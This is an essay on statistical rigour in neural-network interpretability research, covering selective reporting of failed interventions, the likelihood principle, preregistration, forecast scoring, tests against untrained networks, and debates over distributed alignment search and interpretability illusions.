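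He thought much the same about the *Nautical Almanac*, whose predictions of the positions of the Sun, Moon and stars come true every day. People sometimes called this the most convincing proof of the laws of dynamics. Keynes thought the proof's force came from the variety of the cases and the single principle behind them all, and would have been no weaker if the positions had not been predicted in advance. If scientists had to think of every generalisation before looking at the cases, they would make fewer of them, and he saw no reason to expect those few to be any better.

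Keynes could still reject bad generalisations. Lyon Playfair, a nineteenth-century chemist, noticed that the specific gravities of diamond, graphite and charcoal were roughly the square root, cube root and fourth root of 12, the atomic weight of carbon. He thought other elements would probably follow a similar rule. Peirce used this as an example of what goes wrong when people find a pattern and then treat it as a law. Keynes objected instead that Playfair had very few instances and that the rule was unconnected to anything else people knew. Readers can see both faults without knowing how many formulas Playfair tried. Similarly, readers of an interpretability paper can ask how many prompts and models a result covers and whether it agrees with other findings.

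But readers can only consider the number of instances, as Keynes told them to, if they know it. If a team makes a general claim about how honesty works inside a model, the vectors that failed are instances too, and leaving them out misleads readers about that number.

Keynes gave little weight to the worry that statisticians with prior expectations would be tempted to "cook" the evidence. He thought it mattered only when an investigator's impartiality was in doubt. Readers of scientific papers often have that doubt, because they usually can't tell how impartial the authors were. Even an honest researcher may choose the best of thirty results because it seems the most worth publishing.

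### What the likelihood principle covers

Statistics seems to offer a stronger defence of ignoring the search. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Beautiful Probability* discusses an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, in which two medical researchers test the same treatment in different hospitals. One plans to stop after 100 patients. The other has staked his reputation on the treatment and plans to continue until the data indicate a cure rate definitely above 60%. They end up with identical data, and the question is whether the second researcher's plan should count against his results.

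The likelihood principle supports judging a finding on its own evidence. It holds that everything an experiment reveals about an unknown quantity is in the likelihood function, which gives the probability of the observed data for each possible value of that quantity. Berger and Wolpert (1988) show in *The Likelihood Principle* that it implies the stopping rule principle, under which a researcher's reason for ending an experiment is irrelevant to what the data show.

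The invented interventions show how this works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

P(29 misses followed by a hit) = (1 − p)^29 × p

This probability is the same whether the team planned to stop at its first success or to make exactly thirty attempts, so both plans lead to the same conclusion about p.

Berger and Wolpert tell a story to show how strange it can be to judge a result by what the researcher would have done. A scientist brings a statistician 100 observations that seem just significant at the 5% level. The statistician asks what he would have done if they had not been significant, and he says he would have collected another 100. Because of that plan, his result no longer counts as significant. He collects the second 100 and gets a better result, but its significance now depends on whether he would have continued again. That depends on whether he gets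 his next grant, so he asks the funder to turn him down. Under the stopping rule principle, a researcher's reason for stopping does not affect the evidence in the data. The statistician Leonard Savage recalled that when he first heard of the principle, in 1952, he thought it scandalous that a professional could propose something so obviously wrong. Ten years later he could hardly believe that anyone resisted it.

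*Who is allowed to cheat?* (2013) sets out an objection to judging a finding only on its own evidence, which is that the stopping rule affects how likely a persistent experimenter is to find evidence of a difference that does not exist. Berger and Wolpert accept that someone who keeps sampling until the average is far enough from zero can guarantee a standard 95% interval that excludes zero. They argue that values near the observed average are still much more plausible than zero, unless zero was especially plausible to begin with. In that case, a Bayesian analysis should give zero some probability from the start, and may reach a very different conclusion.

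Deciding about selective reporting doesn't require settling that quarrel, because the stopping rule principle applies to the complete data. Jaynes's second researcher publishes the results for all his patients, including those the treatment did not cure. Berger and Wolpert also want any other information that could matter. In one of their examples, observations arrive about once a second or about once an hour, depending on the value of an unknown quantity. Whether sixty observations took a minute or two and a half days is evidence about that quantity, so the arrival times are part of the data. Berger and Wolpert advise researchers to treat all the available observational information as data, and that includes a list of failed interventions.

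Giordano (2025), in *Of course Bayesian inference is susceptible to p-hacking*, works through what happens when the reader sees only part of the record. Suppose a dishonest assistant measures an unknown quantity θ again and again, waits for a reading very close to 20, and passes on only that one. An analyst who treats it as an ordinary reading will conclude that θ is about 20. The correct likelihood has to allow for the selection:

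P(x | θ, selection) = P(x | θ) / P(a reading close to 20 | θ)

For readings close to 20, the top and bottom of this fraction change with θ in almost exactly the same way, so θ cancels out. The assistant would have delivered a reading of about 20 whatever the true value was, so the reading should not change the analyst's beliefs. A hit from a researcher who would have kept trying interventions until one worked is equally uninformative if readers see nothing else.

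Giordano finds that careful statements of the stopping rule principle usually include a condition that rules out cases like this. Edwards, Lindman and Savage, who defended the principle in 1963, discussed a stopping rule that readers should not ignore, but their example was a joke about a naturalist who is counting the lions that drink at a watering hole when they chase him away before he has seen any drink. The three wrote that they could not think of a serious example, but Giordano considers p-hacking to be one.

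Simonsohn (2014), in *Posterior-Hacking*, argued that selective reporting invalidates Bayesian inference as much as it invalidates p-values. Selective reporting can mislead even when every statement is true. Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a clever arguer selling a box that may contain a diamond. He can make only true statements about the box, but he can choose which ones. A paper that reports one genuine hit and omits twenty-nine failed attempts puts its readers in much the same position as the buyer.

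Under the likelihood principle, an interpretability team can therefore stop whenever it likes, even if it hadn't planned to, but it must still report its misses.

### The cost of recording dead ends

A record of every failed attempt would take time to keep and could easily obscure the finding. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda describes a typical project as a mess of results, confusions and loose ends. Readers remember only a few sentences of a paper, so he tells authors to reduce their findings to between one and three claims and to cut other details or move them to an appendix, which few people will read.

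Requiring researchers to report failed attempts might also discourage them from trying unlikely ideas. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda defends curiosity-driven research and says most things a researcher could try are not fruitful. He advises starting somewhere promising, following one's curiosity for about two weeks, and then looking for an objective task that can show whether the result is true and useful. A researcher who had to write up each failed idea formally would try fewer ideas in that time.

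The objective task is important because he, too, thinks researchers can very easily fool themselves. His team spent the first half of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders, tools for breaking a model's activations down into features. They had some mediocre metrics to improve, and he doesn't think he learned much. They made more progress when they began testing what the tools were good for. Sparse autoencoders were quite good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had expected, but worse than simpler methods at detecting or changing a concept the researchers already had in mind.

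The work of keeping a full record of a project is a good reason not to require one. But a team can say in a sentence or two that it tried about thirty vectors at twelve layers and is reporting the best result. That would give readers most of what they need to judge how easily luck could have produced the result.

### Which claims can do without the history

The argument works best for existence claims and for large effects that hold up on new prompts. In both cases, good evidence for the claim remains good when readers learn about the failed attempts.

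The case for judging a finding on its own evidence is much less convincing for claims of understanding. Hooke's drawings showed that cells were real, but did not explain what cells do. Similarly, Olah and Jermyn think the curve detectors show that something is clearly there, but accept that people could argue over what it means. One striking pattern may be enough to show that a network contains some mechanism, but not that researchers can predict what other interventions on it will do.

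Noisy results are a problem even for effect claims. Suppose all thirty honesty vectors are useless, and each measured effect is just random error. The largest of the thirty will still, on average, appear to be about two standard errors above zero. Giordano regards it as deceptive, in Bayesian terms as well, to report the largest of many estimates as though the researchers had chosen it in advance. But there is nothing wrong with reporting it as the largest, provided the analysis takes account of how much the real effects vary. If the real effects are normally distributed around zero, the corrected estimate is:

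corrected effect = measured effect × V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance of the real effects and E is the variance of the measurement error. If V is a quarter of E, an apparent effect of 2 standard errors shrinks to 0.4 standard errors. The other 29 results let the team estimate V, so in this case the failures help establish the size of the one apparent success. Measuring the chosen vector again on enough new prompts would make the correction largely unnecessary.

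Optimisation causes a different problem, which testing on fresh prompts does not solve. If an automated search adjusts a vector thousands of times until the model's answers change, the change may be large and may recur on every new prompt, but it is hardly surprising, because the search was designed to produce it. Olah and Jermyn themselves require researchers to rule out every other source before attributing a pattern to the network, and the search procedure is an obvious one here. To rule it out, readers would need to know how extensive the search was and what the same search finds in a network that lacks the supposed mechanism.

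## The case for stating predictions before the experiment

A team that is asked afterwards how widely it searched may not be able to give a reliable answer. Suppose the researchers with the thirty honesty vectors count their attempts from their notes. They leave out ten vectors that came from a run with a suspected bug, and ten more that differed from earlier ones only in the wording of the prompts. Of the remaining ten, one clearly made the model more honest, and three others improved one of the five measures of honesty that the team happened to record. The team counts all four as successes and reports a hit rate of four in ten. Nobody has lied, and the team could defend each decision, but the rate would have been one in thirty if it had counted every vector and accepted only the clear success.

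People who want predictions stated first object to counts made after the results are known, because researchers then decide what counts as an attempt or a hit while knowing which choices make their results look better. The remedy is to define both before the experiment and report how every prediction turned out.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* set numerical thresholds for its claims before the analysis, which prevented the researchers from quietly weakening a claim that missed its threshold. The paper credits these thresholds with three of its most useful results, because they made failures "sharp instead of negotiable". One result was that estimates from attribution patching, a quick approximation of activation patching, correlated negatively with the measured effects once training had nearly converged.

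### What a preregistration contains

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) discusses whether preregistration would suit natural language processing (NLP), the study of computer systems that handle human language. Before starting their experiments, researchers would record their hypotheses, experimental design and planned analysis on a public platform that dates the entry. They would then follow the plan as closely as possible and report any departures in the final paper. Medical researchers set up the first registries of clinical trials in the 1960s, originally to help experimenters recruit participants. The modern practice of preregistration began in parapsychology in the 1970s, when Martin Johnson, the editor of a new journal, introduced it to make experiments more rigorous.

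The entry for the honesty vectors would name the thirty vectors, the test prompts, a single measure of honesty and the improvement that counts as a hit. It would also need a rule for handling bugs, so that nobody could decide after a disappointing result that the run must have been faulty.

A registered report goes further than ordinary preregistration because peer reviewers assess the plan before any results exist. A journal that accepts a study at this stage cannot later reject it for finding nothing. An editor of *Psychological Science*, writing in the Psychonomic Society's *Arguments for Preregistering Psychology Research*, calls the two practices qualitatively different, since ordinary preregistration only creates a dated record that nobody can alter. The editor admires registered reports but does not think they suit every study. Some research prompted by an event such as a fire or flood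 cannot wait for reviewers.

In AI research, "preregistered" can mean that researchers recorded a prediction themselves rather than in an outside registry. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, predicted that a key quantity would be 0.435, give or take 0.03. Before collecting the data, the researchers wrote this prediction in a file and recorded the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the contents. The paper states openly that its records are local. Such a record guards against later edits and faulty memories, but it gives less protection against a researcher who writes several files and shows only the successful one, because outsiders don't know how many there were.

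Researchers can also fix the size of the experiment in advance. According to *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), a small pilot is enough to predict how much testing a claim about a mechanism will need, so researchers can register the claim together with its testing budget. This is especially helpful when a test is inconclusive, because readers can see whether the budget was adequate. The share of claims left undecided shrinks with the inverse square root of the budget, so halving that share takes four times as much testing.

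### Exploration under its own label

Researchers who preregister can still explore, provided they say which results came from exploring. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of shortcuts in the data used to evaluate automated explanations of networks, is an example. The researchers wrote decision rules before running their follow-up experiments, then added the outcomes, including one marked "not resolved", without editing the rules. They disclosed a departure from one plan, which they had decided on after a trial run but before the full run, and labeled later analyses as post hoc. While replicating another tool's sampling code, they also found an overlap between training and test data, which is a real finding even though they could not have planned it.

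*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules models retain during pretraining, lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. Predictions were unscoreable if a check on the measurement or the intervention showed that the test was not valid, and the researchers never converted these into passes or failures. This partly answers Nanda's point that a failure may reflect a bug instead of a bad idea, because the researchers chose the checks before they knew whether they would have failures to explain. They also named seven results that would count decisively against their claims, and two of them occurred.

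They have also trained three extra copies of their model from new random starting points and left them unexamined, so that they can test further registered predictions on them.

### What forecasters expected of a maze-solving network

In early 2023 a team led by Alex Turner tried a less formal version of this approach. The team studied a network that another group had trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes took the mouse to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead.

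Throughout the project, team members privately recorded predictions so that they would not later believe they had known the answers all along. After the first phase of experiments, but before publishing the results, Turner posted a list of questions online as TurnTrout, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. (Shard theory holds, roughly, that training gives a network several separate drives, each triggered by particular circumstances.) He invited readers to assign a probability to each possible finding.

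Turner also promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive or confirmed his hunches. Without that promise, readers could have taken a forthcoming post as a hint that the methods had worked, since researchers are less likely to share null results.

The team published its main findings that March in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations, and eleven of them visibly tracked the cheese. When the team set a single activation in one of these, channel 55, to a large positive value, the mouse often went towards the matching place in the maze. The table compares this and other findings with the credences of four readers.

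| Question | Readers' credences | What the team reported |
|---|---|---|
| Can researchers easily send the mouse to a range of places by editing at most 0.01% of activations? | 10%, 15%, 35%, 40% | Editing one activation in 32,768 (0.003%) works reliably at the upper right and less reliably elsewhere |
| Does the network have several goals that depend on context? | 20%, 40%, 60%; the fourth reader said it depended on the definition | Yes |
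| Does the network store some influences on its decisions in an obviously interpretable way? | 50%, 65%, 90%; the fourth gave 99% or 15%, depending on the meaning | Yes, as in channel 55 |

All four readers thought such a small edit would probably not be enough. The final version of the question required success in at least 75% of mazes, but the two most confident readers had answered an earlier version without that condition. The team's later paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), instead measured an average probability of taking each correct step towards the target. On 13 × 13 mazes this was 0.647 when the team edited one channel and 0.695 when it edited all eleven. A mouse that took every correct step with probability 0.647 would go straight to a target ten steps away only about 1% of the time, but it might wander and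 still arrive, so these figures do not settle whether the network passed the 75% test.

The team's own record was mixed too. Before the project, Turner had proposed testing whether the straight-line distance to the cheese affected the mouse's choice after controlling for the number of steps. The first analysis found that it did, as the team had predicted. But the team had also expected the mouse to choose the cheese more often when the fork in its path was closer to the top-right corner. The analysis showed the opposite, and the team admitted it was confused. One reader had given the team's expectation only a 35% chance. Mini and colleagues later left the fork's distance from the corner out of their main analysis because, on its own, it predicted the mouse's choice no better than always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese.

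In another test, the team predicted a direction but set no threshold. They thought the eleven channels mainly carried the location of the cheese. If so, replacing the channels' activations with those from another maze should have little effect when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and a much larger effect when it was elsewhere. Across 200 mazes, the most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of cases with the same location and 40% with a different one. But the average change in the probabilities of all moves, measured over 30 mazes, was only 0.88% with the same location and 1.26% with a different one. Turner found this second result a bit weaker than he would have expected if the hypothesis were true, though the team still thought the tests provided "pretty good evidence" for it. They may well have been right, but without a threshold nobody can say whether the second result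 was a hit or a miss.

Turner also admits that "in a fit of passion" he recorded no prediction before moving the activation in channel 55, which became the project's most striking result. The team promised a retrospective comparing its private predictions with the findings, but this does not seem to have appeared. The team mentioned some hits and at least one miss, but readers cannot calculate its overall hit rate.

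Turner wrote the public questions after the first experiments, so their wording could contain clues to the results. The question about interpretable influences gave the example of a positive activation marking where the mouse is trying to go, which is very close to what the team had found.

### Fifteen hypotheses and 300 fresh networks

*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, an abstract by Bugaud on the website of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a stricter procedure called Predict–Intervene–Validate. Bugaud tried it on Elman networks, small recurrent networks that read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next. The claim under test was about "input-invariant dimensions", parts of this memory that do not vary with the input.

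In the prediction stage, the researcher derives a prediction from the proposed mechanism and registers the criterion before generating the test data. Bugaud applied the criterion blind to 300 fresh networks. Given one network with the predicted property and one without, the criterion would rank the pair correctly about 97% of the time. At a cut-off that Bugaud had also registered, 97.8% of the networks the criterion selected had the property, and it selected 92.0% of all the networks that had the property.

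Next, the researcher intervenes by changing weights or holding activations at chosen values, with controls and at several strengths. All 393 of Bugaud's operations on the weights caused the break that the hypothesis predicted. In the validation stage, the researcher freezes every setting and tests whether the claim holds under conditions unlike the original ones. Bugaud's claim held in all 160 cases at 12.5 times the original scale.

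Bugaud also reports that 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed to meet their preregistered thresholds, so the hit rate across hypotheses was about 13%. The success rate across operations on the weights was 100%. Reporting only the 100% would suggest that the researcher's ideas always worked, while reporting only the 13% would suggest that the researcher was mostly guessing, even though predictions based on the surviving mechanism were accurate for networks that nobody had examined.

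Knowing that there were fifteen hypotheses also lets readers estimate how easily some could have passed by luck. If all fifteen were false and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, two or more would pass about 17% of the time, so two survivors would not be very strong evidence by themselves. The blind predictions and the 393 successful operations make luck a much less plausible explanation.

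The method's main limitation is that it needs many networks. Training hundreds of small recurrent networks takes little compute, but nobody can train 300 copies of a leading language model to test one idea about it. Researchers who study a single large model would instead have to predict the effects of new interventions on that model, and the results would be weaker evidence of whether the mechanism exists in other models.

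### Scoring a forecast

Preregistered predictions usually either pass or fail. This gives researchers a reason to avoid interventions that will probably fail, even when the result would be informative. If they state probabilities instead, they can say that an intervention has a 20% chance of working, try it anyway and get credit when it fails.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is a common way to grade such forecasts:

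Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so lower is better. Suppose one team gives careful forecasts for three interventions while another is 90% confident in all of them:

| Intervention | Careful forecast | Result | Careful team's error | Overconfident team's error |
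|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Works | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 20% | Fails | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| C | 60% | Fails | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Average | | | 0.137 | 0.543 |

Both teams have one hit in three interventions, but their scores are very different. B's failure helps the careful team because its error of 0.04 lowers the team's average. C's failure hurts, but less than it would have if the team had claimed to be sure that C would succeed.

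The score also rewards honesty. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is:

expected score = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when q equals p. Overstating or understating confidence therefore worsens the expected score. Over many forecasts, the score favours people who are calibrated, which means that about 20% of the things they call 20% likely happen. The second term is unavoidable and is largest when p is 50%, so even a perfectly calibrated team will score worse on interventions whose outcomes are highly uncertain.

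A forecaster can score well without understanding the model. Suppose somebody knows that one of the thirty honesty vectors works but not which one, and gives each a probability of 1/30. This person scores 0.032, which looks excellent. A researcher who gives 60% to the vector that works and divides the other 40% equally among the rest scores 0.0055. The improvement over the forecaster who knows only the overall success rate shows the researcher's knowledge of the model.

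Scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare because some sets are easier. Entropic Thoughts' *Retrospective* reports an average score of 0.18 in a three-month forecasting tournament, counting only forecasts made before seeing what other entrants thought. An interpretability team with a better score of 0.10 might be better at forecasting or might have had easier questions. The team could improve its score by adding easy predictions, such as that scrambling every activation will ruin the model's answers. Someone outside the team should therefore choose at least some of the interventions.

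Three forecasts are also far too few to show which team forecasts more accurately. In the example, the overconfident team would have scored better if B had worked, and the careful team gave that a 20% chance.

Turner's own forecasts show why a registration should specify which forecast will count, and its date. In January 2023, after seeing one steering vector work in a few mazes, he gave a 60% chance that similar methods could quickly change a language model's values without retraining. He claimed credit for this forecast after steering vectors had become well known. If it counts as correct, it scores 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would get but doesn't prove exceptional foresight. He lowered the figure to 35% on 4 March, which would score 0.42, and raised it to 65% on 9 March, which would score 0.12.

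### Objections from language research

Søgaard and colleagues present their arguments as a dialogue between Zeny, who favours preregistration, and Socart, who doubts it. They discuss peer-reviewed preregistration, so some of Socart's complaints about reviewers' time and bureaucracy do not apply to predictions recorded in a dated file.

Socart worries that registration would favour confirmatory work. He mentions a study of a multilingual language model which found that knowledge transfers best between languages with similar structures. The researchers could hardly have known beforehand which kind of similarity would matter. Zeny answers that they could have registered the range of things they meant to examine, or called the study exploratory and registered nothing. Socart replies that if registration becomes prestigious, supervisors will steer students towards studies that can be registered,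 which Zeny would welcome.

Zeny's answer is less convincing for interpretability. If Olah and Jermyn are right that the field still lacks good hypotheses, pushing students to test the existing ones would be a mistake. That is a good reason not to make registration a condition of publication, but it gives a team little reason not to register a test it already intends to run.

Researchers might also register so many hypotheses, or revise their plans so often, that the registration means little. Reporting every outcome largely solves this, because readers can then allow for the number of hypotheses, as they can with Bugaud's fifteen. Stating probabilities also helps, because a team that registers thirty vectors and gives each a 90% chance of working will score very badly if only one works.

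Peeking at the data before registering a hypothesis is harder to prevent. Søgaard and colleagues imagine the Greek physician Hippocrates studying ten soldiers with brain injuries. He could examine one soldier, register a hypothesis based on that case and test it on the other nine. He could also examine all ten, register only a pattern he has already seen and leave out the idea that failed. In a clinical trial, researchers must register before they assign the first patient to a treatment, but language research has no such clear starting point because most studies reuse existing data.

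Interpretability has the same problem, and its experiments are often so quick that a researcher could run one privately in an afternoon and then register the result as a prediction. But researchers can often create new data after registering, as Bugaud did with new networks. For a large language model, someone outside the team could choose the test interventions after the team had registered its method for predicting their effects.

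Socart even defends some undisclosed changes of hypothesis. He imagines two researchers, Ann and Bob, who both expect the same technique to beat its rivals. Ann finds that a different technique is better and publishes this as if she had expected it. Bob keeps changing datasets until his favourite wins. Ann has served science better, and Socart thinks that if she were not free to change her hypothesis, she might be tempted to do what Bob did. Zeny's solution is to let Ann relabel her work as exploratory, so that she keeps her discovery but doesn't get the extra credit a successful prediction would deserve.

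Publicly predicting a result could also make researchers more attached to their hypotheses and more inclined to manipulate the analysis. This is plausible when they have announced that an idea is right, but it should be less of a danger when they have given it a 40% chance, since they have little reputation to defend if it fails.

Public plans may also cause trouble between teams. Bob could register an idea early, discourage Ann from pursuing it, and then never finish the work. A team can avoid this by publishing only a hash of its plan, which hides the contents and lets the team prove later that the plan existed. But then nobody would learn about ideas the team quietly abandoned.

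Søgaard and colleagues recommend preregistration only for confirmatory research where a false positive could do serious harm, such as work on medical or legal decision support. Most mistakes in language research waste computing power and time, and other researchers can correct them quickly. By the same reasoning, a claim about a model's internal mechanism would need preregistration more if a developer relied on it to decide that the model was safe than if it only suggested the next experiment.

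### Weak theories

Aba Szollosi, Chris Donkin and their colleagues make a more basic objection in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*. They reject both the claim by some supporters that registration solves statistical problems, such as the high chance of a false positive when researchers run many tests, and the claim by others that it encourages researchers to think harder about their theories. In their view, how much a statistical test reveals depends entirely on how well the statistical model represents the theory, and registering the test does nothing to improve a weak connection between them. They also see little reason to expect better theories from people who register. In *Unpacking the Disagreement*, Donkin and Szollosi explain that they originally called preregistration "redundant" because its presence does not distinguish good science from bad.

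The first part of their argument goes too far when applied to selective reporting, because even if a theory is poor, readers are better off knowing that thirteen of its fifteen predictions failed. *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile* argues more modestly that registration separates planned from unplanned research and reduces flexibility that researchers may not notice. According to the abstract, though, planning an analysis in advance takes practice, and researchers still need judgement and humility when they write up what happened.

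But Szollosi and colleagues are right that a registered prediction may have little to do with the theory it is supposed to test. A team could register the prediction that its honesty vector will work on new prompts, but this would still test only the claim that the vector has an effect. The team could also register a hypothesis too vague to fail.

A commenter on TurnTrout's post suggested that researchers write down what they expect if a particular assumption is true and what they expect if it is false. Otherwise, when a prediction fails, they can blame whichever assumption they care about least. For the Dallas prompt, a team could have committed beforehand to what each result would mean by registering what it expected if the model reasoned in two steps and what it expected if the model used a stored link.

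## How often search alone produces a convincing result

All three positions depend on how often a search produces a convincing result when there is nothing to find. If that almost never happens, readers lose little by not knowing how many interventions a team tried before one worked. Researchers cannot estimate the rate from published papers, because few papers describe the search. But they can run the same methods on networks that lack the mechanism and check whether the methods still appear to find it.

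### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis tested many tiny regions of its brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some regions appeared, by luck, to predict the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any case in which researchers run a complete analysis on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation.

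Its simplest example is a version of BERT, a language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. Some correlations were nominally significant but weak, and the researchers did not expect them to survive a correction for the number of tests. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. The probe predicted sentiment better than chance, and the number of tests does not explain this result. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a probe can still learn which scrambled words tend to appear in favourable reviews.

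The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. An opinion poll takes a sample of voters and returns a percentage, which should come with a margin of error. An interpretability method takes a sample of a network's computations and returns an explanation, which should also come with a measure of uncertainty and a test against alternatives. One alternative is that the method would have done equally well on a random network. Researchers can test this by repeating the whole analysis on many random copies:

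p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 100 copies the smallest possible p-value is about .01, and twenty copies are enough to get below .05.

The researchers applied this test to the trained BERT with 1,000 reviews and 100 random copies. Probes at every layer comfortably beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, probes on the middle layers did beat those on the random copies, although by much less than they beat the usual baseline. In a third test, the researchers tried to predict the locations of places from Pythia-160m's activations on their names. They kept the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word before any layer processes it, and randomised the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the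 variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

Three tasks are too few to give a general rate of false discoveries, but they show that beating chance can be a very low standard. The sentiment probes would have met it easily, even though there was no good evidence that the network had learned anything in training for them to detect.

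### Thousands of tries inside one result

The honesty team can count its thirty vectors because people chose each one. Many interpretability methods leave the choice to an algorithm, which may try thousands of candidates before the researchers see one. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a prominent example, distributed alignment search (DAS).

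Researchers start with a hypothesis about the steps a network follows. In the indirect object identification task, for example, a model is given an unfinished sentence such as "Mary and John were in the kitchen, and John handed some milk to" and should continue with "Mary". It might do this by recording whether the repeated name came first or second, then outputting the other name. If so, replacing that record with one from a sentence where the first two names are swapped should make the model output the wrong name.

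No single neuron need hold that record, so DAS looks for a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. To patch from sentence A into sentence B along a direction v of length 1, it computes:

new activation = activation on B + (p_A − p_B) × v

Here p_A and p_B measure how far the activations on the two sentences extend along v. The rest of the activation is unchanged from B.

The search begins with an arbitrary direction and patches many pairs of sentences along it. It compares the network's outputs with those the hypothesis predicts, adjusts the direction slightly to bring the two closer, and repeats. For the MLP activations in one layer of GPT-2 small, a direction consists of 3,072 numbers, and the search can adjust all of them at every step. The usual measure of success is interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network gives the output the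 hypothesis predicts. Researchers normally calculate it on pairs that the search did not use.

That final measurement is a single attempt, and everything before it is search effort. A team could truthfully report that it tested one direction and that it worked. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that aligning a hypothesis with a network often requires testing many possible mappings, and that DAS was designed to make this efficient. The original method replaced a brute-force search. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also automated the choice of how many dimensions to use, which researchers had previously searched for by hand. These improvements save a lot of work but leave fewer separate tries to count.

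### Fitting an algorithm to a network that cannot do the task

The original DAS can only rotate a network's activations before making the swap. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping can also bend and stretch the activations, with no limit on its complexity, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions. The most important are that the network solves the task, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that at every layer some activation would produce each possible output.

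Under these conditions, the mapping can perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network. Because every input produces distinct activations, a complex enough mapping can identify the input, compute the algorithm's answer, and choose an activation that makes the network give that answer, almost regardless of how the network itself solves the task.

The proof shows that such a mapping exists, but not that a search could find it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible mappings on Pythia language models of several sizes, using the task with the two names. The mappings reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on untrained versions of every model, including the two smallest, which never learned the task even after full training. Flexible mappings also reached more than 80% on an untrained network for the simpler task of judging whether two pairs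 of objects are either both matching or both non-matching.

These scores came from test examples that the search had not used, so an ordinary held-out test did not expose the problem. Sutter and colleagues exposed it with a more demanding test, in which the names were completely different from those used in the search and accuracy was low.

This qualifies the earlier conclusion that a held-out test is enough for an effect claim. The patch produces the predicted name on new sentences of the same kind, so the claim is true. But it describes the network and the mapping together, and it would be just as true of a network with random weights. Readers need a test with different material or a comparison with an untrained network to learn what the network contributes.

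Ordinary DAS did somewhat better in the experiment. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, its accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability during training and was nearly perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to see this as support for the idea that networks encode information along directions, but admitted they could not justify the intuition formally. Even the simpler mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

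### A direction that makes its own path

A search over single directions can still mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a toy network whose output equals its input. For an input x, its three hidden units take the values (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the first unit has no effect on it.

Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher wants the network to behave as though it were 5. Copying the third unit from a run on 5 works because that unit carries the signal. But patching along an equal combination of the first two units also works. The first unit differs between the runs but cannot affect the output, while the second could affect it but is always zero. Patching along their combination adds half of the difference in the first unit to each of them. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), so the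 output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as predicted, even though the patch works through a unit the network never normally uses.

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, and they found what they considered a real case in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to find a direction representing the order of the names in an MLP layer that an earlier study had found unimportant for the task. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average. But copying all the layer's activations, including their component along that direction, slightly increased the preference. Much of the direction lay in a part of the activations that doesn't affect the next step of the computation. When they removed that part from the direction, the effect fell to 13.5%, even though patching that part alone had no effect.

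Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defended DAS, which they had helped develop. They applied the same test to the toy network's third unit, which both sides agree carries the signal. When they removed the part of this direction that the output ignores, the patch gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a good explanation. Makelov and colleagues had conceded that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the coordinates used to describe the hidden units would swap the good and bad directions. They argued that this would not work in a real transformer, where the rotated coordinates would have to mix activations from different components.

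The two groups also interpret the GPT-2 result differently. The learned direction made the model choose the other name only 4.2% of the time, although the model normally gets about 92% of these sentences right. Wu and colleagues call this a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to the answer, so one that removes nearly half of the model's preference for the correct name is important even if it seldom changes the answer by itself.

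Wu and colleagues object more strongly to another experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Each direction has thousands of adjustable numbers and only one pair to fit, so success shows very little. If substantiated cases were found, Wu and colleagues would regard them as interesting evidence of hidden causal structure rather than illusions.

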